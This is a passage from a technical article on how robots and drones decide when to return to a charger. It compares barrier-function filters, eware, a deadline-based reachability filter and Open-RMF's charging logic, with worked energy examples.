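$$\dot h\ge-\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the mission asks for.

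For energy, the function is essentially

$$h=E-\frac{P(v)}{v}(L-\delta).$$

Here $E$ is the energy left in the budget, $L$ is the length of the path home, $v$ is the robot's return speed, $P(v)$ is the power it uses at that speed, and $\delta$ is the radius of the charging area. If the rover in the earlier example has 6,000 joules left and 60 metres to drive, $h$ is about 730 joules, ignoring the small radius.

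When $h$ gets close to zero, the program moves an imaginary point along the path towards the charger, and a second barrier function keeps the rover near that point. An ordinary path planner supplies the route and updates it during the mission. If a new route would take more energy than the rover has left, the program keeps the old one and extends it to the rover's current position. This is safe as long as obstacles don't move, which Fouad and colleagues assume.

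Each combination of maze, speed and method was simulated 50 times. With the barrier function, the rover usually reached the charger having used almost exactly its whole budget. At half a metre per second, it explored 5 per cent more area with the barrier function than with a 50 per cent threshold, and 20 per cent more than with a 60 per cent threshold. At the lower speed, it explored 24 per cent less with the barrier function than with the 30 per cent threshold, but with that threshold it usually exceeded its budget.

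A real rover also explored corridors on a budget of 7,000 joules and had used all of it by the time it returned. An operator would want to set the budget below the battery's actual capacity, because the method is designed to use the whole budget.

An earlier barrier method needs much less computing than eware. Naveed and colleagues report that eware used 30 milliseconds for a check every two seconds, while the barrier method used 0.06 milliseconds twenty times a second. That is about 15 milliseconds of computing per second of flight for eware and about 1 for the barrier method. But eware can use a detailed model of the quadrotor and its battery, whereas the barrier method assumed much simpler ones.

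### Headwinds and worn batteries

All these calculations depend on predicting how much energy the return will take. Suppose a quadrotor flies at 10 metres per second through the air and its battery again loses two thirds of a per cent every second. In calm air, a 300-metre return takes 30 seconds and uses 20 per cent of the battery. Against a wind of 4 metres per second, it takes 50 seconds and uses 33 per cent. The outward flight, with the same wind behind it, would have used only 14 per cent, so it would be a poor guide to the energy needed for the return.

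Battery ageing causes a different error, because the battery model in *Eclares* measures the energy used as a fraction of the battery's rated capacity. A battery that has faded to 80 per cent of that capacity will be empty when the model still shows 20 per cent. The 3 per cent left over in the simulation would not cover that gap. Naveed and colleagues leave wind to future work and do not model ageing. The *meSch* scheduler assumes a worst-case rate of discharge, which helps only if the engineers have chosen a rate that allows for old batteries.

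The energy barrier can partly correct for unexpected consumption. About half of the simulated rover's power goes to equipment that runs regardless of driving speed, so driving faster reduces the energy used per metre, up to a point. If the rover draws 5 watts more than expected on the way home, the barrier functions make it speed up from 0.5 to about 0.72 metres per second, which brings its consumption back to the planned 88 joules per metre.

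If the robot draws more than about 7 watts (17 per cent) above the expected power, no speed would bring its consumption back to 88 joules per metre. Speeding up also can't compensate for a worn battery that holds less energy than the budget assumes.

### Arriving by a deadline

*Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that guarantees a robot will reach a target region by a set time despite disturbances such as wind, as long as they stay within known limits. Engineers who know the battery's maximum drain rate can convert the remaining charge into a deadline.

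The filter treats the problem as a game against a worst-case disturbance. A program calculates in advance a value for every combination of state and remaining time. The value is zero or positive exactly when the robot can still reach the target on time without entering a forbidden state. The filter then works much like a barrier function, changing the mission's commands only as much as necessary to keep the value from becoming negative.

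In open air with a wind of at most 4 metres per second, the quadrotor can always move towards the charger at 6 metres per second or more. With $\tau$ seconds left before the deadline, it must therefore be within $6\tau$ metres of the charger, which is 300 metres at 50 seconds and 120 metres at 20 seconds. Within that distance, it may fly wherever the mission requires.

Begzadić and colleagues tested the new filter on a simulated cart that had a swinging pole but no battery. A learning program practised swinging the pole upright and had to bring the cart back to a starting region, nearly at rest, by the end of each 15-second attempt. Without a filter, more than 99 per cent of attempts entered a forbidden state. With a filter that only avoided forbidden states, 0.56 per cent did, but the cart's final position varied widely along the track. With the new filter, 0.07 per cent did, and the cart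 finished in the starting region or very close to it.

In theory that figure should have been zero. The remaining failures probably come from numerical approximation, and a robot that had to reach a charger would need some margin for them. The cart has only four state variables, and the same calculation would be far harder for the quadrotor in *Eclares*, which has 13.

The methods make different assumptions about the route home.

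| Method | Route home | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| eware | A new flight to the charger, planned at each check | The way is free of obstacles, and the battery model is accurate |
| gatekeeper with ReRoot | The cheapest path found through known safe space | Space once known to be safe stays safe |
| Energy barrier function | A path from an ordinary planner | Obstacles stay still, and power use is close to the model |
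| Deadline filter | No stored path, because the calculation covers every state in advance | The engineers know the forbidden states and the limits on disturbances |

### Robots that cannot break off a task

These methods all assume that the robot can abandon its mission at any moment. Open-RMF, an open-source system for coordinating fleets of robots in buildings, does not allow this. In December 2024 a user asked in the forum thread *Apply the Safety Factor for Retreating to Charger During Continuous Tasks (#566)* for robots to charge during continuous work. A developer replied that the current generation of the software could not feasibly support automatic charging breaks during an active task. A robot may be carrying something that physically prevents it from docking, or it may be in the middle of steps that it has to complete in sequence.

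When a robot is idle, Open-RMF does account for the trip to the charger. Another thread, *How doe sthe automatic go to battery task work? (#184)*, explains that the software regularly estimates how much charge the robot would have left if it drove to the charger now, and sends it to charge if the result is too close to a set threshold. By default, this check includes a safety factor, for example 1.2 times the threshold.

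The user, alex-roba, gave each robot a new task as soon as it finished the last one, so the robots were never idle. Between tasks, the software added a charging trip only if it predicted that the next task would take the battery below the threshold, and it did not apply the safety factor. The chargers were far from the work area, and by the time the software scheduled a trip, a robot might have too little charge to reach one safely. The developer agreed that the software should also check the safety threshold between tasks, and opened a request for the change.

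He also suggested splitting long tasks into smaller ones so the planner would have more chances to schedule charging. This works only if the robot can safely leave after each part. In *Automatic charging behaviour (#423)*, another user had split a delivery into separate tasks for picking up a cart and dropping it off, and asked whether a robot might go to the charger with the cart still on top. The same developer strongly advised against splitting tasks that way.

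The next generation of Open-RMF is supposed to make it easier to specify when a robot should pause to charge. The *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap* puts work on existing task management third, after traffic and building equipment such as doors and lifts.

A robot that cannot pause a task has to check before starting that it has enough energy for the whole task. Suppose a delivery uses 15 per cent of the battery, the drive from the drop-off point to the charger uses 8 per cent, and the operator wants a reserve of 10 per cent. The robot should start only with at least 33 per cent. This is the eware check with a complete delivery in place of two seconds of flight, and the same proof applies. But the estimate has to remain accurate for perhaps twenty minutes. If a lift breaks down halfway through, the robot may have to wait with its cart until it no longer has enough energy to reach the charger.
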